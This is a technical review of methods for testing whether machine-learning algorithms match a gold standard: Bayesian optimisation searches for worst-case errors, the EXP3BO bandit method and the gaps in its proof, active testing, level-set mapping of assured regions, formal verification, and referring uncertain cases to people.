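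This objection is right when the average measures the harm that matters and someone has compared it with what happens without the program. Accuracy figures often meet neither condition. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. The system missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the system would find 23 of them and raise 157 false alarms, for an accuracy of about 80 per cent. A program that never raised an alert would be 93 per cent accurate but would find none of the patients with sepsis.

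Trials that measure outcomes are much better evidence. Liu and colleagues also describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which using predictions to advise students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A university could reasonably adopt such a system without knowing its largest deviation, since an unnecessary meeting with an adviser does little harm.

In the pneumonia example, if the hospital knows that the program fails on asthmatics, it can leave those patients to the doctors and use the program for everyone else. The program's remaining errors would cause five deaths, and if the doctors wrongly sent home two asthmatics, the total would be seven deaths, instead of the 25 or 40 that would result from using only the program or only the doctors. The hospital could not have identified which patients to leave to the doctors from the program's average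 accuracy.

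## Searching for the largest disagreement

A hospital can leave asthmatic patients to its doctors only if someone has discovered that its program fails on them. Gopakumar and colleagues look for such failures with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The tester does not draw up a list of tests beforehand. She uses the results so far to choose each new one:

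1. Run the algorithm and the gold standard on a few starting scenarios, and record the deviation in each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the deviation in every untested scenario and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Give every scenario a score that rises with both its predicted deviation and its uncertainty, and choose the one with the highest score. This scoring rule is the acquisition function.
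4. Run the algorithm and the gold standard on the chosen scenario, and work out the deviation.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the largest deviation stops growing or the budget runs out.

Scoring takes only computer time, so the tester can compare thousands of scenarios before she asks the expert or simulator about one of them.

### Predicting the deviation

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar deviations. Its kernel is a function that sets how closely the deviations in two scenarios, x and x′, are related. The 2018 experiments use a squared-exponential kernel, which in its simplest form is

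k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

This equals 1 when the scenarios are identical, 0.61 when they are one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. A test therefore gives a good deal of information about scenarios one unit away and almost none about those three units away.

Let y be the list of deviations measured so far, K the table of kernel values for every pair of tested scenarios, and k the list of kernel values between a new scenario x and each tested one. The predicted deviation μ(x) and its variance s²(x) are

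μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here σ² is the variance of any measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix, a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier results. The variance does not involve y, so it depends on which scenarios the tester has tried but not on their results.

### One step of the search

Suppose x runs from 0 to 3 and measurements have no noise. The tester has found deviations of 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 2. Before any tests, the model predicts a deviation of zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. The tester scores each scenario by adding twice the standard deviation to the prediction.

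| Scenario | Predicted deviation μ | Standard deviation s | Score μ + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| x = 3 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 1.94 |

She tests x = 3 first. Its predicted deviation is slightly lower, but it is further from the earlier tests, so the prediction there is less certain. If the result is 0.3, the score at x = 1 falls to about 1.52, and the best place to test next is between 0 and 2.

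The limits of the range determine where much of the early testing happens. Scenarios at an edge have tested neighbours on only one side, so their uncertainty stays high. If x could go up to 4, the score there would be 2.06, so the tester would try x = 4 before x = 3.

The Gaussian process is only an approximation, and at x = 3 it assigns a probability of about one in three to a negative deviation, although a squared difference cannot be negative. This probably does little harm when the tester only needs to rank scenarios. A badly chosen kernel is more serious. Kernels normally include a length scale, which sets how quickly the relation between two scenarios weakens with distance. With a length scale of 10, two scenarios three units apart would have a kernel value of 0.96 instead of 0.01. If the deviation changes within one unit, the model will then understate the uncertainty in untested regions,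 and the search will neglect them.

### How many tests it takes

In the group's experience, the search commonly finds the maximum within tens of tests per dimension. With three dimensions, it takes perhaps a hundred tests, while random testing might take a million if the region of large deviations is very small.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this experience. It limits the regret, the gap between the true maximum and the largest deviation found. After T tests the limit is proportional to

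√(γ × ln T / T)

where γ measures how much T tests could reveal about the function. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions. With seven dimensions and 1,000 tests, the expression comes to about 190, ignoring an unknown constant. The errors in the group's seven-dimensional experiment are around 1, so the bound promises success eventually but gives no useful limit for the first thousand tests. The paper's introduction gives a far more favourable expression, √(d × ln T / T), which would be about 0.22 here. Its own convergence analysis does not support that figure.

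### Narrow peaks

Gopakumar and colleagues claim that Bayesian optimisation usually avoids "spurious peaks", isolated points where the deviation happens to be high, and mostly settles on broader regions. They compare two functions that are identical except that one has a sharper peak. If the tester has tried the same scenarios on both, her results near the sharper peak will be equal to or lower than those near the broader one. The predicted deviation there should then be lower too, while the uncertainty is the same, so the sharper peak gets a lower score and the search is less likely to go there.

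One of the NIPS reviewers replied that this reasoning holds only for certain kernels, and that other researchers had modified Bayesian optimisation because the standard version eventually finds narrow peaks. The worked example also shows that the argument describes a tendency and is not a proof, because lower results do not always bring lower predictions. The prediction at x = 3 is 0.62 times the result at x = 2, minus 0.07 times the result at x = 0, so a lower result at x = 0 would slightly raise the prediction.

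A tester who needs the true maximum therefore cannot rely on the search either to find a narrow peak or to avoid one.

### Algorithms with several outputs

Some algorithms produce several outputs for each scenario. A network that predicts sixteen properties of an alloy could be 1.6 units out on one and exact on the rest, so its average error would be only 0.1. To avoid missing such a failure, the tester can run a separate search for each output. If she shares 1,000 tests equally among sixteen outputs, each gets 62 or 63. Gopakumar and colleagues call this round-robin search and consider it wasteful, because most of the tests go to outputs with no large errors.

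Their alternative, EXP3BO, runs more tests on the outputs with the largest errors so far. It combines Bayesian optimisation with EXP3, a rule for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the payout from the one she plays. In EXP3BO, each output c is an arm, and playing it means running one more test in that output's own search. The reward g is the largest deviation found for that output so far.

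Each output has a weight ω, which starts at 1. With C outputs, EXP3BO chooses output c with probability

p(c) = (1 − η) × ω(c) / (sum of all weights) + η/C

It then runs the test and multiplies the weight of the chosen output by

exp(η × g(c) / (C × p(c)))

Dividing the reward by p(c) compensates for some outputs being chosen rarely. An output with a probability of 5 per cent is updated once in twenty rounds on average, but its reward then counts twenty times as much.

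The setting η determines how much the rule explores. The paper uses

η = √(C × ln C / ((e − 1) × T))

For 16 outputs and 1,000 tests, η is about 0.16. Each output then has at least a 1 per cent chance of being tested in each round, because η/C is 0.01. No output can receive more than about 85 per cent of the tests in the long run, so at least 150 of the 1,000 should go to the other fifteen.

Suppose the first test finds an error of 0.8 on one of the sixteen outputs. That output's weight rises from 1 to about 1.14, and its probability from 6.25 to about 6.9 per cent. The preference builds up slowly, so the search does not commit to an output because of one early result.

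### Does the guarantee hold?

Gopakumar and colleagues derive limits on the regret of both methods. Apart from constants, these are:

- Round-robin search: √(C × γ × ln T / T)
- EXP3BO: √(γ × ln T / T) + √(C × ln C / T)

With sixteen outputs, √C is 4, so the bound for round-robin search is four times the bound for a search that is told from the start which output to test. EXP3BO's bound has an added term instead of this factor, and the term is about 0.21 after 1,000 tests. The paper concludes that EXP3BO has the tighter bound.

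The proof has a gap, however, because the rewards depend on the rule's earlier choices. An output's reward is the largest deviation found for it so far, which can grow only when EXP3BO tests that output. EXP3's guarantee compares its total reward with that of the best single arm, using the rewards available in each round. The 2018 proof then treats this best arm as if it had received all T tests, although EXP3BO may have tested it only a few times.

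For example, suppose output A shows an error of 0.5 on its first test and never a larger one. Output B has an error of 0.9, but the search would need 300 tests of B to find it, and until then B's largest known error is 0.1. With 1,000 tests in total, EXP3BO would gradually shift towards A and test B only about 130 times. A would offer the higher reward in every round, so EXP3BO's choices would be good by EXP3's standard, but it would miss the error of 0.9. Round-robin search would find that error because it would test B 500 times.

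Bandit researchers had already identified this difficulty. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when rewards depend on a player's earlier choices, and use EXP3 as one of their examples. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret then has no natural interpretation. Arora and colleagues propose "policy regret", which compares the player's result with what she would have earned by following another plan from the start. They prove that no bandit rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. A largest-so-far reward has unlimited memory, because a deviation found in the first test can still set the reward in the thousandth.

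That impossibility result applies to malicious opponents. Here, testing an output further can only raise its largest known error, so a theorem like the group's may be true under suitable assumptions, but the published proof does not establish it.

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2019), mostly the same group, analysed the problem more carefully in *Bayesian Optimization for Categorical and Category-Specific Continuous Inputs* and replaced EXP3 with Thompson sampling. For each output, their method draws one random function that fits the results so far, then tests the output whose function has the highest peak. Their proof tracks how often the method has tried each output, and the factor √C again multiplies the whole bound. When converted into a limit on the largest deviation found, this bound has the same form as the 2018 bound for round-robin search, so the claimed advantage disappears.

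Nguyen and colleagues still describe their method as significantly better than equal (round-robin) allocation, because they add up the shortfall over every test. That total grows each time round-robin search tests an unimportant output. But a tester who only wants the largest deviation needs just one test to find it, so it doesn't matter to her if most of the others find small ones.

Even a complete proof would give little assurance at this scale. *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (Ru, Alvi and colleagues, 2019) states that, for rewards of at most 1, EXP3's total shortfall is at most 2.63 × √(T × C × ln C). For sixteen outputs (C) and 1,000 tests (T), this bound averages 0.55 per test, more than half the maximum reward. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 120,000 tests. The guarantee also requires the tester to rescale larger errors to between 0 and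 1, but the 2018 algorithm lists no such step.

In *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) designed a rule for rewards of this kind, to choose among machine-learning methods while Bayesian optimisation was still tuning each one. They assume that each arm's reward rises with diminishing returns, so no later improvement will be larger than the latest one. Suppose the largest error found so far for output B is 0.3, the last test raised it by 0.001, and 200 tests remain. B's error can then reach at most 0.5, so the tester can drop B if another output already has an error of 0.6.

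Li and colleagues guarantee that their rule does no worse than equal allocation if it can separate the best arm from the others within T/C pulls of each. But the assumption of diminishing returns fails in the example with the late error of 0.9, and their rule would drop that output too. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) extends the idea to rewards that vary at random but still rise on average. Any rule that saves tests by neglecting unpromising outputs risks missing a large error in an unusual place in one of them.

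### The two experiments

The group tried the method on two neural networks. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random starting points.

| | Alloys | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| What the network predicts | Amounts of 16 phases in an aluminium alloy | Which digit an image shows, from 0 to 8 |
| Gold standard | The simulator Thermocalc | The known digit in each image |
| Scenario x | Percentages of seven added elements | Two amounts of shear and an angle of rotation |
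| Largest overall error before the search | 0.27, on the training compositions | 5.7%, by grid search |
| Largest overall error found by the search | 0.59 | 7.1% |
| Worst single output | The phase Al12Mn, with an error of 1.05 | The digit 2 |

### Alloys

A phase is a part of an alloy with uniform physical and chemical properties, and the mix of phases determines the alloy's strength. Thermocalc computes the phases from the composition, but each calculation is computationally intensive. Gopakumar and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 compositions of aluminium 7000 alloys, then trained a small neural network to imitate Thermocalc. The network had two hidden layers, of 14 and 36 units.

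Within about 200 tests, the search found the composition with an error of 0.59, averaged over all phases. It contains 6.04 per cent copper and 4.89 per cent magnesium, whereas the composition with the largest training error contains 2.06 per cent copper and 0.18 per cent magnesium.

This is good evidence that errors on the training data understate the worst case, but weaker evidence for Bayesian optimisation, because the network was fitted to the training compositions and would probably do worse on any new ones. A fairer test would compare the search with 200 new compositions chosen at random. Neither experiment makes this comparison, even though the main argument for the method is that random testing takes too long.

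The multiple-output test treated each phase separately. The largest single-phase error on the training data was 0.75, and EXP3BO found one of 1.05, again at a very different composition. The group compared it with four alternatives:

- Round-robin search, which takes the phases in turn.
- Random choice of a phase, followed by Bayesian optimisation of the composition.
- SMAC, an established optimiser that uses a collection of decision trees in place of a Gaussian process.
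- An "oracle" that puts every test into the phase with the largest error.

EXP3BO outperformed the first three methods and came close to the oracle, and it tested the right phase more than any other. But the group identified the oracle's phase by running a Bayesian optimisation for each phase, so nobody knows whether a larger error exists.

The alloy problem also did not really need a bandit rule. EXP3 suits cases in which the tester learns about one output at a time. The group's other alloy search averaged the error over all sixteen phases, so each of its tests must have produced all sixteen errors. A tester could therefore update sixteen Gaussian processes after each Thermocalc run and use all of them to choose the next composition, which would probably take far fewer runs.

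The number of tests matters because another reviewer had asked what happens if assurance needs more expert labels than training did. The overall search used about a fifth as many Thermocalc runs as the training data, but the search for the worst phase continued for 1,000 tests, as many as in the network's training set. A simulator can supply that many answers given enough computing time, but a recruiter or a clinician may not be able to.

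### Digits

For the digit experiment, the group distorted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by shearing each image by up to 0.2 in each direction and rotating it by any angle. They left out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. They then trained LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on 54,051 distorted images. Its mean training error was 4.1 per cent.

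A grid search, which tries settings at regular intervals, found a largest error of 5.7 per cent. Bayesian optimisation found 7.1 per cent, with the images rotated by 175.7 degrees, almost upside down, and one of the shears at its limit of −0.2. The difference is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the spacing of the grid. A finer grid might have found the same setting. It would have been practical to run, because distorting an image does not change which digit it shows, so the existing labels still applied.

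When the group looked for the digit with the highest error, EXP3BO selected 2. It did better than SMAC and about as well as round-robin search and random choice. The reviewer who had questioned the claim about narrow peaks also asked why round-robin search was faster in the experiments and gave competitive final results. The published explanation is that distorted 2s, 4s and 7s are easy to confuse, so several digits have similarly high errors.

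The number of tests may explain more. In the digit experiment, round-robin search could give each of the nine digits about 55 of the 500 tests, or 18 for each of the three dimensions. That is nearly enough by the group's rule of thumb. In the alloy experiment, each phase got about 62 tests for seven dimensions, or 9 per dimension, so directing tests to the worst phase helped more. If this is right, a tester with few outputs and few dimensions may as well use round-robin search, which is simpler and tests every output equally often.

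Ru and colleagues, one of whom was also an author of the 2018 paper, found a different weakness in EXP3BO. It fits a separate Gaussian process for each option and shares no information between them, so it needs many tests when there are many options. Their method uses one model for all the data and outperformed EXP3BO wherever they compared the two. They left EXP3BO out of one problem because it would have needed 17⁵ models, about 1.4 million. They used general optimisation problems rather than tests of an algorithm against a gold standard, but a tester would face the same difficulty in finding the worst result for every combination of several categories, such as occupation, nationality and type of degree.

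### What changed after the reviews

The reviews describe a method they call "Hedge BO", which combined Bayesian optimisation with Hedge, an older bandit rule. The published paper uses EXP3 instead, on the grounds that Hedge needs the reward of every arm in every round, while the tester sees only the reward of the output she tests. The change makes the method fit the problem as the paper states it, although all the rewards were available in the alloy experiment.

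One reviewer reasonably called the method mainly a combination of well-known algorithms. At another reviewer's request, the published version cites earlier work that used Hedge with Bayesian optimisation to choose between acquisition functions. The group applied these algorithms to a new problem and introduced the idea of treating each output as an arm, with its largest error as the reward.

The reviewed draft presented the claim about narrow peaks as "Theorem 1". The published version presents it as an illustrative example and adds that testers may need a specialised version of Bayesian optimisation if narrow peaks cause trouble. The digit results also seem to have changed. A reviewer was surprised that the hardest setting involved almost no rotation, whereas the published search settled on a rotation of nearly 180 degrees. The draft also described building trust "between humans and machines",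 and a reviewer pointed out that only the humans' trust was at issue. The published abstract refers more carefully to assuring humans about machines.

### Searching for failures in cars and aircraft

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles have long searched simulations for failures, but the 2018 paper cites none of this work. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers methods that treat a system as a black box and look for disturbances that make it fail, such as the movements of another aircraft that defeat a collision-avoidance system. It distinguishes three tasks, which the notation for deviations can express:

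- Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system fails, so that f(x) > τ.
- Finding the most likely failure means choosing, among the scenarios with f(x) > τ, the one with the highest probability p(x).
- Estimating the failure probability means adding up p(x) over all the scenarios with f(x) > τ.

The Deakin search is closest to falsification. If the user has set a tolerance τ, the tester can stop as soon as she finds a deviation above it, because that one scenario shows that the algorithm fails. If she continues to the maximum deviation, she also learns how badly it fails. If the search never finds a deviation above τ, it is harder to say what she can conclude.

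The 2018 method looks for the largest failure, however rare it is. Knowing the most likely failure may often be more useful, but a tester can identify it only if she knows how often each scenario occurs.

### Active testing

Other researchers have used similar models to choose tests for a different purpose. In active testing, the tester wants to estimate the algorithm's average error over a large pool of unlabelled cases but can label only a few of them. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the standard assumption that labelling is the main expense, as it is when an expert has to read every case.

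Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose cases with the help of a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct answers. When errors are squared differences, the chance of choosing a case is proportional to

(A(x) − m(x))² + v(x)

where A(x) is the algorithm's output, m(x) is the surrogate's prediction of the right answer and v(x) is the variance of that prediction. The rule resembles the Deakin score in that it favours cases with a large predicted error or high uncertainty. But the tester draws cases at random with these probabilities instead of always taking the highest.

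The tester then has to correct for having favoured difficult cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are hard and the program gets half of them wrong, while it gets only 2 per cent of the other 900 wrong. Its true error rate is 6.8 per cent. If she checks 50 hard and 50 easy applications, she will find about 26 errors, which would suggest a rate of 26 per cent. Giving the hard cases a weight of 10 per cent and the easy ones 90 per cent brings the estimate back to 6.8 per cent. Kossen and colleagues calculate a weight for each case from its chance of selection, so that the estimate is right on average.

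The Deakin search does not estimate an average, so it needs no such correction and its results do not give an error rate. If it finds thirty large deviations in 200 tests, that does not mean the algorithm goes wrong 15 per cent of the time.

Active testing selects cases from an existing pool, while Bayesian optimisation can propose any scenario in the range, including an alloy that nobody has made. Bayesian optimisation can therefore find failures that no existing case would reveal, but it needs a gold standard that can be applied to cases that have never occurred.

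### ALT-MAS and the case against the worst case

The Deakin researchers moved towards active testing with ALT-MAS, a framework that Ha and colleagues published in 2021. The user chooses one or more measures, such as overall accuracy or the share of 2s that a program recognises. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of plausible answers instead of one, predicts the correct label for each unlabelled case. The tester then asks the expert to label the case that would most reduce uncertainty in the chosen measures.

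The surrogate can mislabel some inputs without affecting the estimate of the program's accuracy. If an image shows a 0 and the program under test labels it a 5, the program's answer is correctly counted as wrong as long as the surrogate predicts any digit except 5. ALT-MAS also learns to recognise cases in which the program is probably right, and uses the program's answers in those cases as extra training data for the surrogate.

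Ha and colleagues tested the framework on three digit-reading programs. One was highly accurate, one was right about 71 per cent of the time because its training was stopped early, and one was right about 12 per cent of the time because it was trained on pictures of clothing. Starting from 100 labelled images, ALT-MAS usually estimated the measures better than a standard method for choosing training data. Labelling images at random worked very well for the accurate program but badly for the one trained on clothing. The evidence is limited because each experiment had only three repetitions and all used the same collection of digits.

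In an appendix, Ha and colleagues reject the 2018 paper's approach of judging a program by its worst case, calling it "an overkill" because the worst case is often just an outlier. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that Bayesian optimisation mostly avoids isolated peaks. A search that settles on broad regions of high deviation will seldom find outliers, so if it often does find them, the 2018 paper's account of the kind of failure it would reveal was too optimistic.

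The disagreement is partly about the type of output. ALT-MAS deals with programs that put each case into a category, and for these the worst individual case is almost worthless as a measure because all mistakes are equally large. The 2018 experiments measured numerical errors for the alloys and error rates for the digits, and one odd image could hardly affect an error rate. The objection is therefore convincing for single yes-or-no decisions, but much less so for scores or for error rates under particular conditions.

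## When an algorithm may be called assured, and what to do when it may not

A search for the largest deviation can prove that an algorithm fails, but it cannot prove that the algorithm is sound. Let M be the largest deviation found so far. The true maximum may lie in a scenario that nobody tried, so the tester knows only that

M ≤ f(x*)

She cannot accept the algorithm, no matter how many deviations below the tolerance τ she finds, unless something limits how large the deviation can be at inputs she has not tested.

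The Gaussian process that guides the search can supply such a limit. From its prediction μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), the tester can say that the deviation very probably lies between μ(x) − β × s(x) and μ(x) + β × s(x), where a larger β is more cautious. She can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Failed:** she has observed a deviation above τ.
- **Assured:** the upper limit μ(x) + β × s(x) is no higher than τ in any scenario in X.
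- **Undecided:** neither of these is true.

Gopakumar and colleagues want to give users the second verdict, but their search is designed to reach the first.

An assured verdict is reliable only if the assumptions behind the upper limit hold. The deviation has to vary smoothly, but some programs' outputs change abruptly. A program that rejects everyone with less than five years' experience rejects an applicant with 59 months but not one with 60. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) restricts Gaussian processes to functions that are at least continuous and compares them with classification methods for models with discontinuous outputs. The kernel also has to match how quickly the deviation changes.

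Finally, X must be bounded, because uncertainty grows with distance from the nearest test. In the worked search example, a scenario far from every test has a predicted deviation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 2, the upper limit on its deviation is 2, so if X were unbounded, no program could be assured at a tolerance below 2.

### Mapping the assured region

A program cannot be called assured if it fails in even a small part of X. Level-set estimation is more informative because it classifies each scenario separately, dividing X into scenarios where f(x) ≤ τ and those where f(x) > τ, using as few tests as possible.

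In the worked example, the tester had found deviations of 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 2. With a tolerance of 0.5 and β = 2, her map looks like this:

| Scenario | Deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.2, measured | Passes |
| x = 1 | Between 0 and 1.61 | Undecided |
| x = 2 | 0.6, measured | Fails |
| x = 3 | Between 0 and 1.94 | Undecided |

The program as a whole has failed because of x = 2, but it may still be usable at other values of x. The model gives a 55 per cent chance that the program is within tolerance at x = 1 and a 57 per cent chance at x = 3, so the tester needs more results.

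A search for the maximum would go where the deviation might be highest. A search for the boundary goes where the verdict is most doubtful. According to *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026), the first method for this was the straddle heuristic, which scores each scenario by

β × s(x) − |μ(x) − τ|

The score is high if the prediction is uncertain or close to the tolerance. It comes to 1.11 at x = 1 and 1.44 at x = 3, so of these two the tester would try x = 3. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, a paper from the Deakin group, divide instead of subtracting:

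s(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − τ|)

The small number ε stops the search from returning endlessly to scenarios that lie almost on the boundary. With ε = 0.1, the scores are 5.9 at x = 1 and 5.5 at x = 3, so this rule ranks x = 1 higher. With ε = 0.2, it would rank x = 3 higher, because a larger ε gives more weight to exploration.

Suppose the tester tries x = 1 and finds a deviation of 0.3. At x = 0.5, which she has not tested, the model now predicts 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The upper limit is 0.48, so that scenario passes. Every scenario from 0 to about 1.19 passes, so she has an assured region after three tests.

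However, this result is sensitive to the kernel's length scale and to β. If the length scale were half as long, the same three results would give an upper limit of 1.41 at x = 0.5, and the scenario would be undecided. With β = 2, the deviation at a given scenario has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding its limit under the model, which is acceptable for one scenario but not for a thousand. A simple, cautious calculation shows that a β of about 3.9 is enough to be 95 per cent sure that the limits hold in all 1,000 scenarios. The upper limit at x = 0.5 then rises to 0.73, which also leaves the scenario undecided.

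*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026), a paper on mobile-phone networks, states the stricter requirement that the whole estimated region must lie inside the true safe region with a chosen probability. Finding the best such region exactly is generally intractable, so the method approximates it.

Assurance also takes many more tests than refutation when there are several inputs. In the example, tests one unit apart were close enough to assure the scenarios between them. If each input spans ten units, a grid with the same spacing needs 11 tests for one input, 1,331 for three and about 19 million for seven. The alloy search, with seven inputs, found its largest average error in about 200 tests.

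### The Deakin group's level-set methods

The group first applied level sets to assurance in *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which addresses problems with many input variables. The paper defines the region of interest as the inputs for which the model's output differs from the true answer by at most a threshold h. It replaces the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, which handles many variables better, and chooses the tests that would give the most information about which side of the threshold each input falls on.

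In their assurance experiment, Ha and colleagues tested DeepPerf, a neural network that predicts how fast software runs under different settings. They used two datasets, one with 14 settings and 3,456 cases and the other with 33 settings and 13,485 cases. Their method mapped the region more accurately than the three established methods on both. On a separate alloy problem, it reached an F1-score of 90 per cent within 300 tests, while the others reached roughly 65 to 80 per cent. F1 combines the share of selected cases that belong in the set with the share of the set that the method finds. Ha and colleagues recommend their method only for problems with more than about ten inputs, because Gaussian processes did better on simpler ones.

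The experiment is less useful as a model for assurance for two reasons. First, the researchers set the threshold h so that 80 per cent of the inputs would be within it, rather than basing it on a user's tolerance. In another version they set it as a fraction of the largest deviation, so a worse program gets a more generous tolerance. Second, the method has no undecided category, and assigns every input to one side of the threshold according to the network's best prediction, however uncertain that is.

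A map with a high F1-score can still give many false passes. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 scenarios are within tolerance, and a map passes 95 per cent of them, while 95 per cent of all its passes are correct. It then passes 8,000 scenarios, of which 400 are out of tolerance, and a user relying on the map could not tell which.

The 2024 method, C2LSE, leaves a scenario x undecided if the prediction is within β standard deviations of the threshold. For its assurance test, the group trained the digit-reading program LeNet-5 on undistorted images, then scaled, rotated and sheared the test images in two directions. They wanted to map the distortions at which the program misread fewer than 4 per cent of digits. C2LSE did better than four other methods on this problem and five others, though its advantage was smaller here than on problems where the region to be mapped was split into scattered patches.

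Ngo and colleagues prove that any scenario their method leaves unclassified will probably lie within 2ε of the threshold once the number of tests T is large enough that

T/γ ≥ β² × C₁/ε², where C₁ = 2/ln(1 + 1/σ²)

As before, γ measures how much T tests could reveal, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. With β = 2, ε = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 173. For four inputs and a squared-exponential kernel, γ may grow as fast as (ln T)⁵. Ignoring constants, that would require about 580 million tests, while the grid used to check the digit results had only 23,958 settings. The theorem shows that the method works given enough tests, but the evidence that it works with few tests comes from the experiments. The stated probability applies to each scenario separately and depends on the Gaussian process describing the deviation well.

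The group's newest method, TRLSE, handles up to 1,000 inputs (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026, *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*). It keeps small boxes, called trust regions, around places where the function seems to cross the threshold, and each box has its own Gaussian process. A box grows if its predicted values fall on both sides of the threshold and shrinks if they do not. TRLSE replaces boxes that become too small. On one problem with 33 inputs, it took about 12 minutes of computing, compared with 11 hours for the Bayesian neural network.

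TRLSE's accuracy guarantee covers only the scenarios outside the boxes. As the researchers argue, the boxes take up an insignificant share of the space's volume when there are many inputs, but real cases are not spread evenly over the space. If most applicants are close to the boundary, the guarantee could fail to cover most of the decisions. TRLSE also drops the undecided category again.

The 2024 paper acknowledges Research Council grant DP210102798. This is very likely the grant for the verification project, since GrantConnect, the Australian government's register of grants, lists that project among those starting in 2021. The group's third aim, revealing the scenarios in which an algorithm is assurable, is therefore further advanced than the project's list of highlights suggests. However, its methods only produce maps, and people must still decide whether to use the program.

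*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) separates the two tasks. Its decision depends on whether the probability of failure exceeds a set limit, so it gives priority to tests that could change that decision. If the limit is 1 per cent, for example, a program that fails in 0.9 per cent of cases may need more testing than one with a similar boundary that fails in 0.1 per cent. The method assumes a continuous function and handles about five to ten inputs.

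The deviation may also vary within a scenario, for instance because two recruiters would score the same application differently. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) maps the inputs for which the probability of a bad output stays below a threshold. A tester could use such a map to require, for example, that the program's score be within two points of the scores given by at least nine in ten recruiters.

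### Formal verification

Formal verification can justify an assured verdict without assuming that the deviation is smooth. The verifier analyses the program's internal calculations and proves a statement about every input in a given range, rather than running the program on one scenario after another. Ashmore and colleagues list model checking and mathematical proof among the methods of formal verification. Both the verifier and the developer need more than black-box access, because the proof uses the network's parameters.

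A very small network shows how this works. Let g be the length of an applicant's career break in years, from 0 to 5, and let the network calculate

score = 6 − max(0, g) + max(0, g − 2)

Each "max" term is a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero unless its input is positive. The quickest check treats the two units separately. The first subtracts at most 5 points and the second adds at least 0, so the score is at least 1. This limit is correct but too low to be very useful.

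A more exact check divides the range at g = 2, where the second unit switches on. Below 2, the score is 6 − g, which lies between 4 and 6. Above 2, it is 6 − g + (g − 2), which is always 4. This proves that any career break of up to five years lowers the score by at most two points.

The number of pieces makes this difficult. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of units switched on and off, or about a quadrillion for a network with 50 hidden units, the size of the alloy network. Many combinations cannot occur, and a verifier can often rule out large groups of them at once. Exact methods have handled networks with a few hundred hidden units, such as those in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For much larger networks, verifiers usually rely on looser limits, like the score of 1 above, which may be too weak to prove the property even when it is true.

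Formal verification also needs a property that someone can write as a formula. A verifier could prove that more experience never lowers an applicant's score, or that changing the applicant's name never affects it. It could not prove that the program's scores stay within two points of the recruiter's, because there is no formula for her judgement. Formal verification therefore suits congruence with a specification much better than congruence with an expert.

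Legal duties are especially hard to specify. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll argues that laws are often ambiguous because legislators could not have agreed on anything more precise. People act on their best reading of the law and settle disputes afterwards. A proof that a program obeys one reading would not settle such a dispute.

Images raise a similar problem, since nobody can write a formula over pixels for "the same face, turned slightly to the left". NVIDIA describes a framework called AuditAI that checks such changes using a generative model, a network that creates images from a short list of numbers. Some of these numbers control recognisable features, such as the angle of a face to the camera. The verifier checks that a specification, such as accuracy above 95 per cent, holds over a range of these numbers. This makes the property much easier to state, but the result applies to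 real photographs only as far as the generative model reproduces them faithfully.

### Restricting use and referring cases to people

If a program fails or is undecided in part of X, its user can restrict it to the assured region and have a person decide everything else. This works only if someone can tell which region a case falls in before the program decides it. A hospital can send asthmatic patients to a doctor if their records mention asthma, but it can't separate patients this way if the regions depend on something nobody recorded.

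The program's usefulness depends on the share of decisions it can take, which is the sum of p(x) over the assured region, where p(x) is how often scenario x occurs. The region's size does not show this share, because a region that covers 80 per cent of possible scenarios might contain 97 per cent of actual applicants or only 40 per cent.

Suppose 8,500 of 10,000 applications fall in the assured region, 1,000 are undecided and 500 are in a region where the program fails. If the recruiter takes three minutes to read an application, reading the last two groups takes 75 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. If another 200 test readings, which take 10 hours, moved 800 applications from undecided to assured, she would save another 40 hours a year.

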